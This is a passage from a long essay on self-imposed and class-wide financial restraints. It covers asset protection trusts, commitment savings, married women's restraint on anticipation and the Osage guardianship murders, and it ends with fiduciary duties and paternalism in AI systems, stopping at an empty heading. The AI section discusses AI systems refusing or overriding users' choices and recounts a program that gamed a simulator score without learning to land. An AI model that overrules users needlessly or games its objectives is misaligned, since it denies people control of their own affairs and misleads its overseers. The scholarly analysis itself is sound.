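Specialists rarely list self-control among the purposes of these trusts. The American College of Trust and Estate Counsel names asset protection and, in some designs, lower transfer taxes as the main goals. The American Bankruptcy Institute's slides add lower state income tax and planning before a marriage. A lawyer whom Jason quotes recommends the trusts to people such as doctors, who may face future claims, and only for money they "don't need to live on". Someone afraid of her own spending has nearly the opposite need, because she wants to protect the money she will live on.

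They are also an expensive form of discipline. At Alper Law's prices of $10,000 to $15,000 for setup and $2,000 to $5,000 a year in trustee fees, Ana would pay between $50,000 and $115,000 over 20 years.

Oklahoma's law is the clearest sign that a trust people set up for themselves can serve solely to protect them from creditors. Hirsch (2006), in *Fear Not the Asset Protection Trust*, observed that an Oklahoma settlor can take back the fund whenever he likes, while his creditors cannot reach it and no court can make him revoke the trust. Such a trust leaves him free to waste everything. Hirsch attributed the statutes to competition among states, writing that "States are vying for trust business". *A Fresh Look at State Asset Protection Trust Statutes*, by a Columbia law professor, similarly concludes that use of the statutes is growing, despite doubts about enforcement, because they give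 investment professionals something useful to sell.

Some settlors surely want protection from both creditors and their own spending, and in most states a settlor who has signed the trust cannot demand the money back. But nobody seems to have counted how many settlors want to restrain themselves, and the features that state legislatures compete over, such as short deadlines for creditors' claims, do not help a spendthrift save.

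Hirsch tells readers in his title not to fear these trusts. His earlier argument that commercial lenders can allow for the risk supports that advice, at least for loans made after the trust exists. A bank that lent before then can challenge the transfer. The old rule is also easy to avoid. Ana can put her money into a "hybrid" trust, which names only her relatives as beneficiaries but gives somebody else the power to add her later. If lawyers can get nearly the same result this way, the rule mostly affects people with poor legal advice.

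But few people can or will part with $1,000,000 to protect someone else, as Ana's mother did. Ana gives up much less when she protects her own money, so many more debtors might do it. Lenders could adjust even if many did, but an injured pedestrian could not. Mississippi's insurance requirement is a sensible response to that problem. A $1,000,000 policy would have covered only a fifth of Will Sligh's judgment, but it would have paid him more than three times what Gene Lorance's trusts held.

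### Savings accounts that lock

Savings accounts allow a cleaner test of whether people benefit from binding themselves, because the sums are small and creditors hardly matter. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) reports the best-known experiment, which Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin ran with a Philippine bank. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked deposits until the customer reached a date or savings target of their choice. The account paid no extra interest, so customers had no reason to want it unless they wanted the restriction.

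Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. That average includes everyone who turned the account down, so the effect on those who opened one was probably much larger. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were especially likely to accept, as one would expect of people who foresee their own temptation.

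The lock may have worked partly by keeping other people from the money. In a follow-up published in 2010, the same economists found that the offer gave women more say in household decisions. A wife who can truthfully tell her husband that she can't withdraw the money has protected it from him as well as from herself. The experiment shows that a lock can raise savings, but it is weaker evidence that the saver's own impulses were the problem.

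Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), also based on an experiment in the Philippines, is less encouraging. A bank offered customers a savings account for which they chose a schedule of regular deposits and the penalty for abandoning it. About 27% accepted. Average bank savings rose substantially, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and lost money.

John's likely explanation is that many people chose penalties too small to change what they did. Suppose a saver expects skipping a deposit to be worth 100 pesos to her, but when the day comes it is worth 300. She agrees to a penalty of 150 pesos, thinking it will be enough, and then skips the deposit and pays it. A saver who foresaw the full 300 would have chosen a larger penalty or not signed up, and one who foresaw no temptation would have seen no need to sign up. Both would have done better than the saver who underestimated her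 temptation.

Stricter commitments are not always better. In *Loose Knots* (2014), Dean Karlan and Leigh Linden compared two savings schemes for pupils in Uganda. One restricted the money to education, and the other paid it out in cash meant for the same purpose. The looser scheme attracted more savings and, when combined with outreach to parents, raised test scores. The stricter one had no detectable effect.

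Mariana Carrera and colleagues cast doubt on whether signing up for a commitment contract shows a wish for restraint. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), they offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too seldom, and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. Some of the people who accepted both must have been confused, or reluctant to say no to the researchers.

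These experiments involved modest stakes and short periods. Ana would be committing $1,000,000, perhaps for life, with no chance to learn from a first attempt. If most of John's savers misjudged a penalty they had chosen themselves, Ana's signature is decent evidence that she wants restraint, but not that she has chosen the right amount. She would learn more from a trial year with part of the money.

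### The self who binds and the self who objects

Suppose Ana puts her money in a trust that allows the bank to refuse to return it. Five years later she asks for the money back, and the bank refuses. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person bound only to himself is not bound, since whoever can bind can also release. If the Ana who signed and the Ana who objects are the same person, she seems entitled to release herself from the agreement. The trust gives the bank the power to hold her to it, but that power doesn't explain why the bank should do so.

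One could instead treat the two Anas almost as different people, each with her own values. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives the example of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. In middle age he does ask, and she may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

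Treating the young Russian and his older self as different people makes the promise harder to cancel, but it undermines the reason for trusting self-imposed restraints. If the older man is in effect somebody else, then the young man, like Ana's mother, bound another person who never agreed.

When someone asks to undo a protection they set up for themselves, the answer should depend on what has changed since. Suppose Clara, while free of her gambling addiction, instructs a trustee to refuse her cash if she relapses. If she calls from a casino asking for money, the trustee should follow her earlier instruction, because she foresaw exactly this state and judged that she would think badly in it. If she asks again after five steady years because she wants to buy a flat, the trustee should agree, since she remembers why she signed and knows things she didn't know then.

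John Stuart Mill gave a general reason to favour the later self when a commitment lasts a long time. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he argued that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. He made an exception for someone who tries "to decide irrevocably now" what will be good for him in the distant future, because that person has not yet experienced the life he is deciding about. Mill therefore wanted the law to be wary of enforcing contracts that leave no way out.

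Clara may sound equally reasonable in both calls. A delay can help, since a craving usually passes sooner than a considered plan. If her trust released the money only six months after a written request, which she could cancel at any time, the delay would stop most casino withdrawals but few purchases of flats. A determined addict could still wait six months, so Clara might also require a doctor's agreement, though that would give another person a veto over her recovery.

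All of these arguments apply only when the person who signed is the one restrained. Ana chose the terms, can remember her reasons, and stands to gain if they were good ones. None of this is true of her children. If her trust covers them too, her consent doesn't count as theirs, however wisely she chose. Thomas Jefferson made a similar point about public debts and constitutions in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that a generation's power to bind the country should last about 19 years.

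A family fund differs from a public debt because Ana's children can refuse their shares. But this defense relies again on the argument that a giver may set terms for her own property, which has nothing to do with self-restraint. Arkansas allows these trusts to run for 90 years. If Ana signs at 40 and dies at 85, hers could last another 45 years, restraining only people who didn't make the decision to set it up.

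## Protection imposed on whole classes of adults

Ana did not ask her children before restricting them, but she knew them and could judge what each one needed. Lawmakers and judges have also restricted adults without assessing them individually, simply because they were married women or Native Americans. In England, settlors could stop a married woman from selling her future income. The United States controlled land and money that belonged to Native Americans themselves. These restrictions lasted for generations, so they show how protecting a whole class works out.

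A rule based on status restrains a person from the start and leaves him to persuade somebody to lift the restraint, whereas guardianship of an individual spendthrift took away control of his money only after a judge found against him. In nineteenth-century Massachusetts, a judge could appoint a guardian for someone whose drinking, gambling or idleness was using up his property and exposing his family to want. Somebody first had to bring a complaint, often a town official who feared having to support the family. The accused then got notice and a hearing.

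### Married women and the restraint on anticipation

Under English common law, a husband controlled his wife's property, including whatever she acquired during the marriage. The Court of Chancery, which enforced trusts, allowed a father to leave property to trustees for his daughter's "separate use", so that her husband had no claim to it. But she could sell or mortgage her income as freely as a single woman, so her husband could press her, "by kicks or by kisses" as the saying went, to do that and hand him the proceeds.

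In the late eighteenth century Lord Thurlow, then Lord Chancellor, accepted a clause, known as a restraint on anticipation, that forbade a married woman to sell or pledge income before it fell due. Hansard's *HL Deb 05 July 1949 vol 163 cc894-918* (1949) records a belief that he did it to help a relative. Lord Eldon upheld the restraint for wives, though in *Brandon v. Robinson* he refused to let a settlor restrain a man this way. Judge Gaston of North Carolina explained in 1837 that English lawyers had introduced such clauses to protect wives from "the undue influence of their husbands".

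With the clause in place, a husband in debt could take at most each payment as it arrived, because no buyer would pay for income that his wife could not sell. Like the Philippine savers with locked accounts, she could truthfully tell him the rest was out of reach. The clause removed the lump sum that made the bullying worthwhile, though nobody counted how many wives it saved from ruin.

Judges doubted for years whether the clause could bind a woman who was single when she received the gift, until Lord Cottenham settled in *Tullett v. Armstrong* (1840) that it could. The restraint took effect only when she married, lapsed if her husband died or they divorced, and returned if she married again. A woman who could not sell a year's income while married, however careful she was, could therefore waste the whole fund once widowed. The rule makes sense as a way to protect women from their husbands,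 but not from their own bad judgement.

The Married Women's Property Act 1882 gave wives ownership of their own property, which removed most of the original reason for the clause. But solicitors kept copying it from their books of standard forms, and it spread from heiresses to families of modest means. Wives could also use it against shopkeepers. The Spectator's *The Spoilt Child of the Law* gave the example of a woman with £1,000 a year who buys goods on credit and then declines to pay. The tradesman wins his case, but he can collect only from the unrestrained property she had on the day she bought the goods.

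A court could lift the restraint for a particular purpose if it thought this would benefit the wife. Sir Hartley Shawcross, the Attorney-General, told the House of Commons in 1949 that judges used the power narrowly and that an application cost between £50 and £100. He described several cases he knew of. One woman's husband was gravely ill with tuberculosis, and doctors said he would recover in Switzerland. Nearly all the couple's money was in her restrained trust, and she could not afford to ask a court to release it. A retired couple were paying 4.5% on their mortgage while the wife's fund earned 3.5%, so each £1,000 they could not use to repay the loan cost them £10 a year.

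### How Parliament ended the restraint

An expert committee reported in 1934 that the restraint was "no longer consistent with the present position of married women". It noted that the restraint stopped a wife from raising capital for a business or profession. The next year Parliament banned the restraint in new wills and settlements but left existing restraints in force. Five women's organisations objected that this kept older wives under a restraint that younger ones would escape. They also complained that a wife faced the "humiliation and expense" of asking a judge for permission to use her own property.

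Lady Mountbatten had inherited £1,400,000 from her grandfather, but higher taxes had cut her yearly income from £80,000 to £4,500, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *British Heiress Can Anticipate Income From Trusts* (1949). She asked Parliament for an Act that would release her alone from the restraint. Some MPs replied that if the restraint was unfair to her, it was unfair to every wife, and the government brought in a general bill.

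Viscount Simon opposed cancelling terms chosen by settlors, many of whom had since died. A father who wanted to restrain a son had to use a discretionary trust or a gift that ended if the son tried to sell it, and those restraints would stay in force. A father who had used the simpler clause to restrain a daughter would lose that restraint, and it was too late for him to choose another. The complaint is reasonable for fathers who had thought about the clause, but Shawcross guessed that nine in ten had not and had merely signed what their solicitors drafted. He contrasted the clause with a discretionary trust, which a parent creates after deciding that a particular son or daughter cannot manage money. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Jowitt, observed that the proverb about a fool and his money applied as much to men as to women.

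The Commons supported the bill by 180 votes to 47, and the UK Parliament's *Married Women (Restraint upon Anticipation) Act 1949* ended the remaining restraints that December. Auchmuty (2017), in *Married Women (Restraint Upon Anticipation) Act 1949*, argues that abolition came only because people had begun to see the restraint as a burden on men. The debates partly support her argument. Women's organisations had asked for full abolition since the 1930s, and Shawcross admitted that the government would probably not have acted without the Mountbatten bill. However, the complaint that forced the issue came from a woman who was having difficulty with tax.

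Getzler describes the English trusts for married women as one of the templates for the American spendthrift trust. Most American states let settlors restrain any beneficiary, which removed the inequality between wives and other adults. England later removed it by freeing wives from the restraint.

### Allotted land

The argument that a settlor may set terms on his own property could be made for a father who restrained his daughter's inheritance, but not for the General Allotment Act of 1887, because the people it restrained already owned the land. The Act let the President divide reservations, which tribes held in common, into individual allotments, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The United States held each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage the land and the state could not tax it. The government could buy the remaining "surplus"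 land and open it to settlers.

The Act's supporters thought that private ownership would turn Native Americans into self-supporting farmers, but that they would lose their land to speculators if allowed to sell it before learning its value. The supporters were often right about the speculators. But the restraint applied equally to experienced traders and to people who had never handled money.

The Burke Act of 1906 allowed the Secretary of the Interior to end the trust early by issuing a fee patent, a document giving full ownership, if satisfied that the owner was "competent and capable" of managing his or her affairs. As written, the Act required a finding about each owner. But in 1917 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Cato Sells, announced that the government would release every adult it found as competent as "the average white man". It later extended release to owners with at least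 half white ancestry, whatever their experience. Within a few years it had released nearly 21,000 people from its supervision.

The U.S. Congress (1921) used the same comparison in a law that extended the restrictions on the Quapaw tribe's land for 25 years, except where the Secretary found an owner to be as competent as "the average white man". White men did not have to meet this standard, and about half would have failed it if it had been applied literally.

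Removing the restrictions could do as much damage as imposing them. Once an owner had a fee patent, the state could tax the land and lenders could foreclose on it. Officials issued some patents to people who had not asked for them, and some of these owners lost their farms because they did not pay taxes they had never owed before. When Congress reconsidered the policy in 1934, officials reported that Native American land had shrunk from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million. Owners had parted with roughly 23 million of the lost acres after receiving fee patents.

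This is the best evidence that the trusts protected people, since owners could not lose land in the same way while the government held it. It doesn't show that the owners were incapable, because some sold willingly and others faced a new tax with little cash to pay it. The government itself disposed of more than twice as much land as the owners did, by taking about 60 million acres of "surplus" land from the tribes and opening it to others.

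### The missing accounts

In 1934 Congress stopped dividing reservations and extended the existing trusts indefinitely. That kept the remaining land from buyers, but when an owner died, the allotment usually passed to all the heirs together. If each owner left four heirs, a 160-acre farm had 64 owners after three generations, each with the equivalent of 2.5 acres. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, where the owner with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. The tract earned $1,080 a year in rent, and the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it.

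The government leased out much of this land for grazing, timber and oil, and was supposed to credit the proceeds to the owners' accounts. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in 1996 because owners could not find out what the government had collected or paid. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that the government had breached its duty to account for the money. Officials spent years searching for records, many of which earlier officials had lost or destroyed. Another judge concluded in 2008 that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was likely to provide, though an appeals court set his decision aside.

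The parties settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the agreement the following year. About $1.5 billion went to account holders. The other $1.9 billion was mainly for buying small shares of land from willing owners, so that tribes could use the land as a whole. Because so many records were missing, nobody could establish how close the settlement came to what the government owed as trustee. Without reliable accounts, the owners couldn't check the government's management against the trust's terms, as beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can.

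### The Osage and their oil

The Osage Nation had bought its reservation, in what is now Oklahoma, with money from the sale of its land in Kansas. In 1906 Congress divided the surface among the members but reserved the oil and gas for the tribe as a whole. Each of the 2,229 people on the roll received a headright, an equal share of the income. According to *How Marriage and Murder Were Used to Steal Osage Oil Riches* (Schilling, 2023), oil leases brought in more than $30 million in 1923, or over $13,000 for each headright.

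The 1906 law let Osage adults apply for certificates of competency, which freed most of their land from restrictions. *Lands Allotted Among the Osage Indians* (Rarick, 1978) explains that a 1912 Act let Oklahoma's county courts appoint guardians for Osages they found incompetent. The Act required federal officials to report and take action against any guardian who was wasting an estate. On paper, then, each guardianship required an individual finding of incompetence and was subject to federal oversight.

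In 1921 Congress went further and limited adults without a certificate to $1,000 of their income each quarter, although nobody had shown that any of them was wasting money. The Interior Department was to invest the rest. At the average 1925 payment of $3,350 a quarter, the owner would receive $1,000 and the government would invest up to $2,350. The same Act declared all Osages to be citizens, and it lifted restrictions on the land of adults with less than half Osage ancestry, regardless of how they managed their affairs.

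The $1,000 quarterly limit also applied to payments to guardians. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Work v. United States ex Rel. Lynn* (1924) that the federal department had to pay a ward's guardian up to that amount and invest any excess itself, but could not tell the guardian how to invest the money he received. If the department disapproved of his investments, it had to complain to the county court that had appointed him. An Oklahoma court held in *Wright v. Lamb* that the limit bound only the department, not the county courts.

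Schilling, drawing on the journalist Dennis McAuliffe, writes that guardians kept everything above the $1,000. The law gave them no right to this money, but some evidently received more than the limit, since in 1925 Congress ordered guardians to return anything they had received above $4,000 a year for each adult.

### Theft and murder

The Indian Rights Association, an advocacy group, estimated in 1924 that guardians had taken at least $8 million from their Osage wards. It reported that they charged exorbitant fees, took kickbacks from shopkeepers who overcharged the wards, and withheld money for basic needs. Judges handed out guardianships to reward political supporters. Also in 1924, the Interior Department charged two dozen lawyers who served as guardians with corruption, and all the cases ended in pleas. Some guardians did try to help their wards, but it is hard to say how many, partly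 because the official records of at least some guardianships are sealed in the county courthouse, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Transcript In Trust Episode 4 The Guardianship*.

Oklahoma's county courts harmed other tribes as well as the Osage. A 1908 law gave the courts authority over those tribes' estates, and the Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that judges then appointed many guardians without regard to their fitness. Prospective buyers influenced the valuations of Native American children's land and then bought it cheaply.

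Some people killed for the money. On 28 May 1921, the bodies of two Osages, Anna Brown and Charles Whitehorn, were found within about 40 miles of each other (Library of Congress, 2021). Brown's mother, two other sisters, a brother-in-law and a cousin also died between 1918 and 1923. Her surviving sister, Mollie Burkhart, inherited the family's headrights. Mollie's husband, Ernest, was helping his uncle, the cattleman William Hale, kill her relatives and was also poisoning her. The National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders, Register of Guardians*, list Ernest as the guardian of the couple's two children.

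Hale and Ernest Burkhart both received life sentences, and according to the Osage Nation's *Did You Know?*, Hale was paroled in 1947. The FBI's *Osage Indian Murder Cases* (1953) counted two dozen suspicious deaths before its investigation began. Some historians estimate that about 60 people were killed, and others believe there were hundreds. The journalist David Grann found a federal logbook recording which wards had died under guardianship. Eight of one guardian's eleven wards had died. A ward's death does not prove that the guardian caused it, but Grann thought far too many had died for the deaths to be natural.

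The restraint on headrights protected the owner's income from buyers, but its form gave murderers a motive. An outsider could not buy a headright but could inherit one, and until 1925 the law let a white husband inherit from his Osage wife. A swindler who could have bought the headright cheaply would have had less reason to want its owner dead. The 1921 limit did not start the killings, since members of Mollie's family had begun to die three years earlier.

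### What the 1925 law changed

The U.S. Congress (1925) addressed several of these faults. Guardians had 30 days to file a full account under oath, and both the court and the federal superintendent had to approve their spending in writing. Nobody convicted of killing an Osage, or of arranging the killing, could inherit from the victim. Only heirs of Native American ancestry could inherit restricted property from an Osage of half or more Native American ancestry.

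That last rule exempted people who were already married, so it would not have stopped Ernest Burkhart from inheriting if Mollie had died before his conviction. According to Rarick, Congress tightened the rule in 1950, reportedly because people were using Mexicans of Native American ancestry to satisfy it.

The Act also moved towards individual findings. Adults without certificates could ask for their whole future income, and the department could pay it without supervision unless it found, after notice and a hearing, that they were squandering money. But ancestry still mattered, because the Secretary could revoke a certificate for squandering only if the holder had more than half Native American ancestry. According to Rarick, no court could review that decision.

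Congress removed some of the ancestry tests in 1978. It also let certificate holders ask to have their certificates revoked, and the Secretary had to agree, so an adult could choose some of the restrictions that earlier laws had imposed. Rules of the Bureau of Indian Affairs (2005) still classed the part of an adult's quarterly tribal income above $1,000 as "surplus funds", which could be spent only with the Secretary's authorisation.

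### Bad principle or bad administration

Defenders of such restraints could say that the restraints failed because the wrong people ran them. The dangers were real, since husbands did take their wives' money and speculators did cheat new landowners. Honest guardians, proper accounts and a cheap way to apply for release would have prevented much of the harm in Oklahoma and in the Cobell case. The 1925 law supports this view, because Congress named specific abuses and wrote rules against them.

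The English restraint is the best test of this defence because it did harm even without corruption. The trustees of the woman whose husband had tuberculosis had apparently stolen nothing and paid her on time, but the rule itself kept her from using her own money to save him. A cheaper court application might have helped her, but however well the system was run, she would still have had to convince a judge to let her do what any unmarried woman could do without asking.

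The way a status-based restraint is administered is also hard to separate from its principle, because the restraint weakens the people best placed to complain about it. Under the 1925 Act, an Osage adult without a certificate could not take on valid new debts unless the federal government approved them. This protected him from moneylenders but could also make it harder to hire a lawyer on credit. English wives had no vote for most of the years the restraint on them existed. Mark, the autistic New Yorker, also depended on trustees who neglected him, but a judge eventually noticed his case. When a government restrains a whole class, its officials can treat a ward's complaint as further proof that she doesn't understand money.

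Individual hearings are better than class-wide restrictions because they let competent people stay free and require whoever wants the restraint to produce evidence. The Oklahoma guardianships show, however, that hearings are not enough. State law there required a finding of incompetence, but a judge who could put a political ally in charge of a rich ward's estate had a reason to make that finding. A hearing protects people only if the judge gains nothing from the result and someone independent can review it.

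The Osage mineral estate shows that a restraint on sale can work well for a whole group. Members could sell land once it was free of restrictions, and many did, but no member could sell the oil beneath it, and the Osage still own the minerals. The restraint applied equally to every member and did not depend on anyone's supposed incompetence. The Osage did much of the management themselves through their tribal council, though the federal government supervised it and had the final say.

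Thurlow's clause is easier to defend than the American rules, at least for its first century, because it responded to a power that the law gave husbands rather than to any weakness in wives. The direct remedy was to remove that power, as Parliament did in 1882. A judge in the 1790s could not do that, but he could prevent a husband from bullying his wife into signing away her future income.

Letting each wife opt out would have weakened that protection, because a husband who could force her to sell could also force her to opt out. When a married woman transferred land, English law had an official question her apart from her husband to check that she consented. A similar interview could have let wives sell if they freely chose to, and it would have tested for pressure instead of competence. It would not have helped a wife who was too frightened of her husband to tell the official the truth.

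## Fiduciary duties and paternalism in today's AI systems

Companies now sell AI systems that give advice about money, health and personal troubles, and some can also buy things for the user. When a user asks for something that seems bad for her, the system must comply, object or refuse. Its developer influences that choice through training and written rules.

Suppose Clara, who is addicted to gambling, uses such a system. It could interfere with her in several ways:

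| What the system does | Example | What Clara can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to assist | A chatbot won't suggest how to bet $10,000 | Ask another chatbot, or just place the bet |
| Limits access | Software on her phone blocks betting sites | Use another device, or walk into a casino |
| Controls assets | A system holds her $40,000 a year and can refuse to release it | Very little, unless somebody can overrule the system |

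An AI system has power like a trustee's only when it controls a person's assets. Most of the published proposals and rules for AI concern advice and refusals to help. A chatbot that refuses requests sensibly may still be unfit to run a discretionary trust.

### Benthall and Shekman's procedure

Several legal scholars have approached the problem through fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally and carefully for another person when holding power over her affairs. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, wrote an early guide for engineers whose employers owe such duties. It has six steps:

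1. Establish the context in which the system will work, including its purposes, roles and rules.
2. Identify the principals, meaning the people the system must serve.
3. Assess those people's best interests.
4. Combine the interests if there are several principals.
5. Make the system loyal by aligning it with the interests assessed.
6. Make it as careful as the context requires.

Paternalism can enter at the third step. Lawyers interpret loyalty in two ways. On the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions, while on the best-interests model he uses his own discretion for her benefit. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model because users can't foresee everything a complex system will do, and because the system's design may manipulate what they ask for. One very mild example they give is an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user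 deleted them by accident.

Working out what is good for someone is hard. Engineers can infer it from her behaviour, ask about her preferences or measure her well-being. But behaviour is an unreliable guide when people act against their own interests, and stated preferences change with the wording of the question. Well-being surveys reflect much that is unrelated to the AI system's task.

The standard way of inferring goals from behaviour assumes that a person chooses the action *a* with the highest value of *r* + β*V*, where *r* is the immediate reward and *V* is the expected value of what follows. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, measures patience. Ben was ready to sell 20 yearly payments of $40,000 for $300,000. If β is 0.89, a dollar next year is worth 89 cents to him now, so the payments are worth about $292,000 and he should sell. If β is 0.95, they are worth about $488,000 and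 he should keep them.

A system that has data only on the sale cannot determine whether Ben is selling because he is impatient or because he hasn't done the arithmetic. Benthall and Shekman cite a proof that an irrational person's goals cannot, in general, be recovered from behaviour alone. They also suggest that a system might learn what someone wants and then advise him as if he were more patient. For Ben, that could mean using a discount factor of 0.95 when his own is 0.89. He could ignore the advice, but a system that blocked the sale on the same calculation would be strongly paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because it would overrule how much Ben cares about his later years.

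Their procedure does limit this danger by confining each system to a defined role. Judging Ben's diet would be outside the role of a system that manages investments. A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary, because people ask it about everything.

### Who owes the duty

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, applies fiduciary duty to general-purpose chatbots, arguing that companies design them to seem like trusted advisers. A fiduciary chatbot would refuse to give advice on self-harm. But it could answer a question about the best vape while mentioning the risks, and it could suggest a helpline to a user who showed clear signs of a gambling problem. Erickson would consider how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else, but leaves open exactly where to draw the line.

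Erickson argues that a duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy an AI system, in response to the objection that a tool cannot owe anybody a duty. Marks developed the legal case for this in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026). He argues that an older proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries failed because users had not really delegated anything to the platforms or come to depend on them in the way fiduciary law requires. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites users to place that kind of trust in them.

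Marks proposes that courts decide whether fiduciary duties arise by looking at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. Where the duties arise, the deployer (the company that offers the system to users) would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of what the system undertook to do, and could not escape these duties through its terms of service. He thinks courts can begin without new legislation.

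Making the deployer responsible also gives users a remedy when a well-meaning company harms them by deploying a system with the wrong goal. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, distinguishes the company's loyalty from the system's loyalty, which she equates with alignment to the user's goals. She recounts a 1998 experiment in which engineers trained a program to land a simulated aircraft, but it reached its target score by exploiting errors in the simulator and never learned to land.

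The duties Marks proposes would restrain the company much more than the user. The duty of loyalty would forbid kickbacks, self-dealing and the exploitation of emotional reliance, but it would give the company no authority over what the user does with her own money. A trustee's duties, by contrast, come with the power to withhold money. Farr had to inquire into Cappy's needs because he was deciding whether to pay him. These proposals include a trustee's duties but not that power, so they offer little support for an AI that controls people's assets.

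Some policy proposals have a mildly paternalistic side. *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called for a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, especially in finance and healthcare. According to the trade publication Forkast, *Designing Loyalty* questions whether disclosure protects consumers, who often can't see when an agent favours a seller in return for payment. Forkast also reports that Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill in June 2026 with fiduciary-style duties that users could not waive. A user could not then accept a disloyal agent in return for a discount, even if she wanted to. This is a much smaller restraint than a spendthrift clause, because she could still do as she liked with her money.

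### Whether an AI can be a trustee

A company might owe fiduciary duties for its AI, but Brown argued in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that English law does not allow the AI itself to be a trustee. An AI is not a legal person, so nobody can hold it to account. Trustees may delegate some tasks to agents, but the law assumes that those agents are also legal persons. Brown would therefore let an AI keep records and calculate shares, while human trustees decide when to pay.

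Brown also argues that trusteeship depends on conscience. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself, and the court made him give up the profits. The rule was strict because it was meant to keep trustees from temptation, and Brown doubts that it makes sense for something without a conscience.

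Brown also argues that current AI lacks the judgement for some decisions, such as one a court made in a 1987 case. One person was entitled to 57.5% of nearly all the shares in a company that owned a Torquay hotel. Handing over his shares would have given him control of the company, and a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority one. The court had all the shares sold instead, to be fair to the other beneficiaries. This is Brown's weakest argument, because the extra value of a controlling stake is a standard point in valuing companies, and current chatbots can explain it.

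Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries*, which is about company directors, offers the best reply to the argument from conscience. Li borrows the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's idea that society needs compassionate judgment more than compassionate judges. The question is then whether an AI can achieve the role's legal purpose. Farr and the lawyer who spent nothing on Mark presumably both had a conscience. A program that only prompted somebody to visit Mark every month would have served him better.

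Trust law also accepts banks as trustees, and a bank has no conscience apart from its employees'. Brown could answer that the employees' conscience is enough, but the people behind an AI could supply one too. A bank differs from an AI because it has legal personality, has money to pay damages, and is subject to the courts' jurisdiction.

Accountability is therefore the stronger ground for Brown's conclusion. He criticises Anselmo Reyes's view that an AI could be an acceptable trustee even of a discretionary trust, with human "protectors" to assist it and contractual remedies for programming errors. Brown points out that these safeguards don't make the AI a legal person. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, likewise would require an AI to have legal personhood before it could manage a firm, and would let the owners keep the power to remove it.

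Suppose an AI trustee wrongly refused to pay $15,000 for Ana's operation. She would need to know why it refused, whom to sue and whether that defendant could pay. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that responsibility is hard to assign because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does. A legislature could settle whom to sue by making one company legally responsible for every decision, but finding out why the system refused would remain a technical problem.

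Li concedes that AI fiduciaries would struggle with complex ethical dilemmas, and suggests that they work with humans rather than replace them entirely. That would satisfy Brown only if the humans actually made the decisions. A bank officer who approved every recommendation without reading it would fail in his duty to think about the decision, however good the recommendations were.

### When interference by an AI is unjustified

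An accountable and competent system could still wrong the people it protects. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) sets out when it would, starting with an example of two friends on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but, distracted by their conversation, steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. Pulling him off is justified because he would have wanted it, didn't know he was making a mistake, couldn't be told in time and suffered very little from being pulled.

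Interference by an AI, or by someone using one, is unjustified if any of these is true:

- The protector has misjudged what the person values.
- The person is acting on well-informed and considered values.
- There is a chance to give the person the missing information and let him choose.
- The interference burdens the person more than the risk it averts.

The second condition protects David, who has a fair offer and a sound plan, and the third protects Ben, since someone can show him the arithmetic. The third condition is especially demanding for a chatbot, which is already talking with the person and can nearly always tell him what he is missing. It matters less for a car that brakes when its driver is distracted, because there is no time to explain.

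Clara doesn't lack information. London and Heidari allow for cases like hers through restraints that people place on themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages while drunk. The restraint must target specific behaviour that the person foresees and wants to prevent, and it must be limited in time and extent. Clara's instruction to deny her cash if she relapses would qualify, provided it had an end date.

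They also state a general test in mathematical form. Let *Q* be the lives open to a person before an interaction and *Q′* those open to her afterwards. Let *M* be the lives in *Q* that are best by her own values, *v*. The interaction is permissible only if

∀*b* ∈ *M* ∃*b′* ∈ *Q′* : *v*(*b′*) ⪰ *v*(*b*).

For every life she counted among the best, she must still have one at least as good. The values are not added into a single total, so a gain in one does not make up for a loss in another. If David wants to run a medical practice, a safer income doesn't make up for losing the chance to do so. This requirement is far stricter than the calculation in which savings for careless heirs could outweigh losses to prudent ones.

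London and Heidari do not intend engineers to turn the test into an automatic compliance check. They think protectors will often be wrong about what other people value, and recommend keeping paternalism to a minimum. They also note that paternalism often works through coercion, as when a relative gets an older person to accept a monitoring device by threatening to withdraw support. Controlling resources that someone depends on makes such threats possible, whereas an AI system's refusal to answer a question usually does not.

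### What developers tell their models to do

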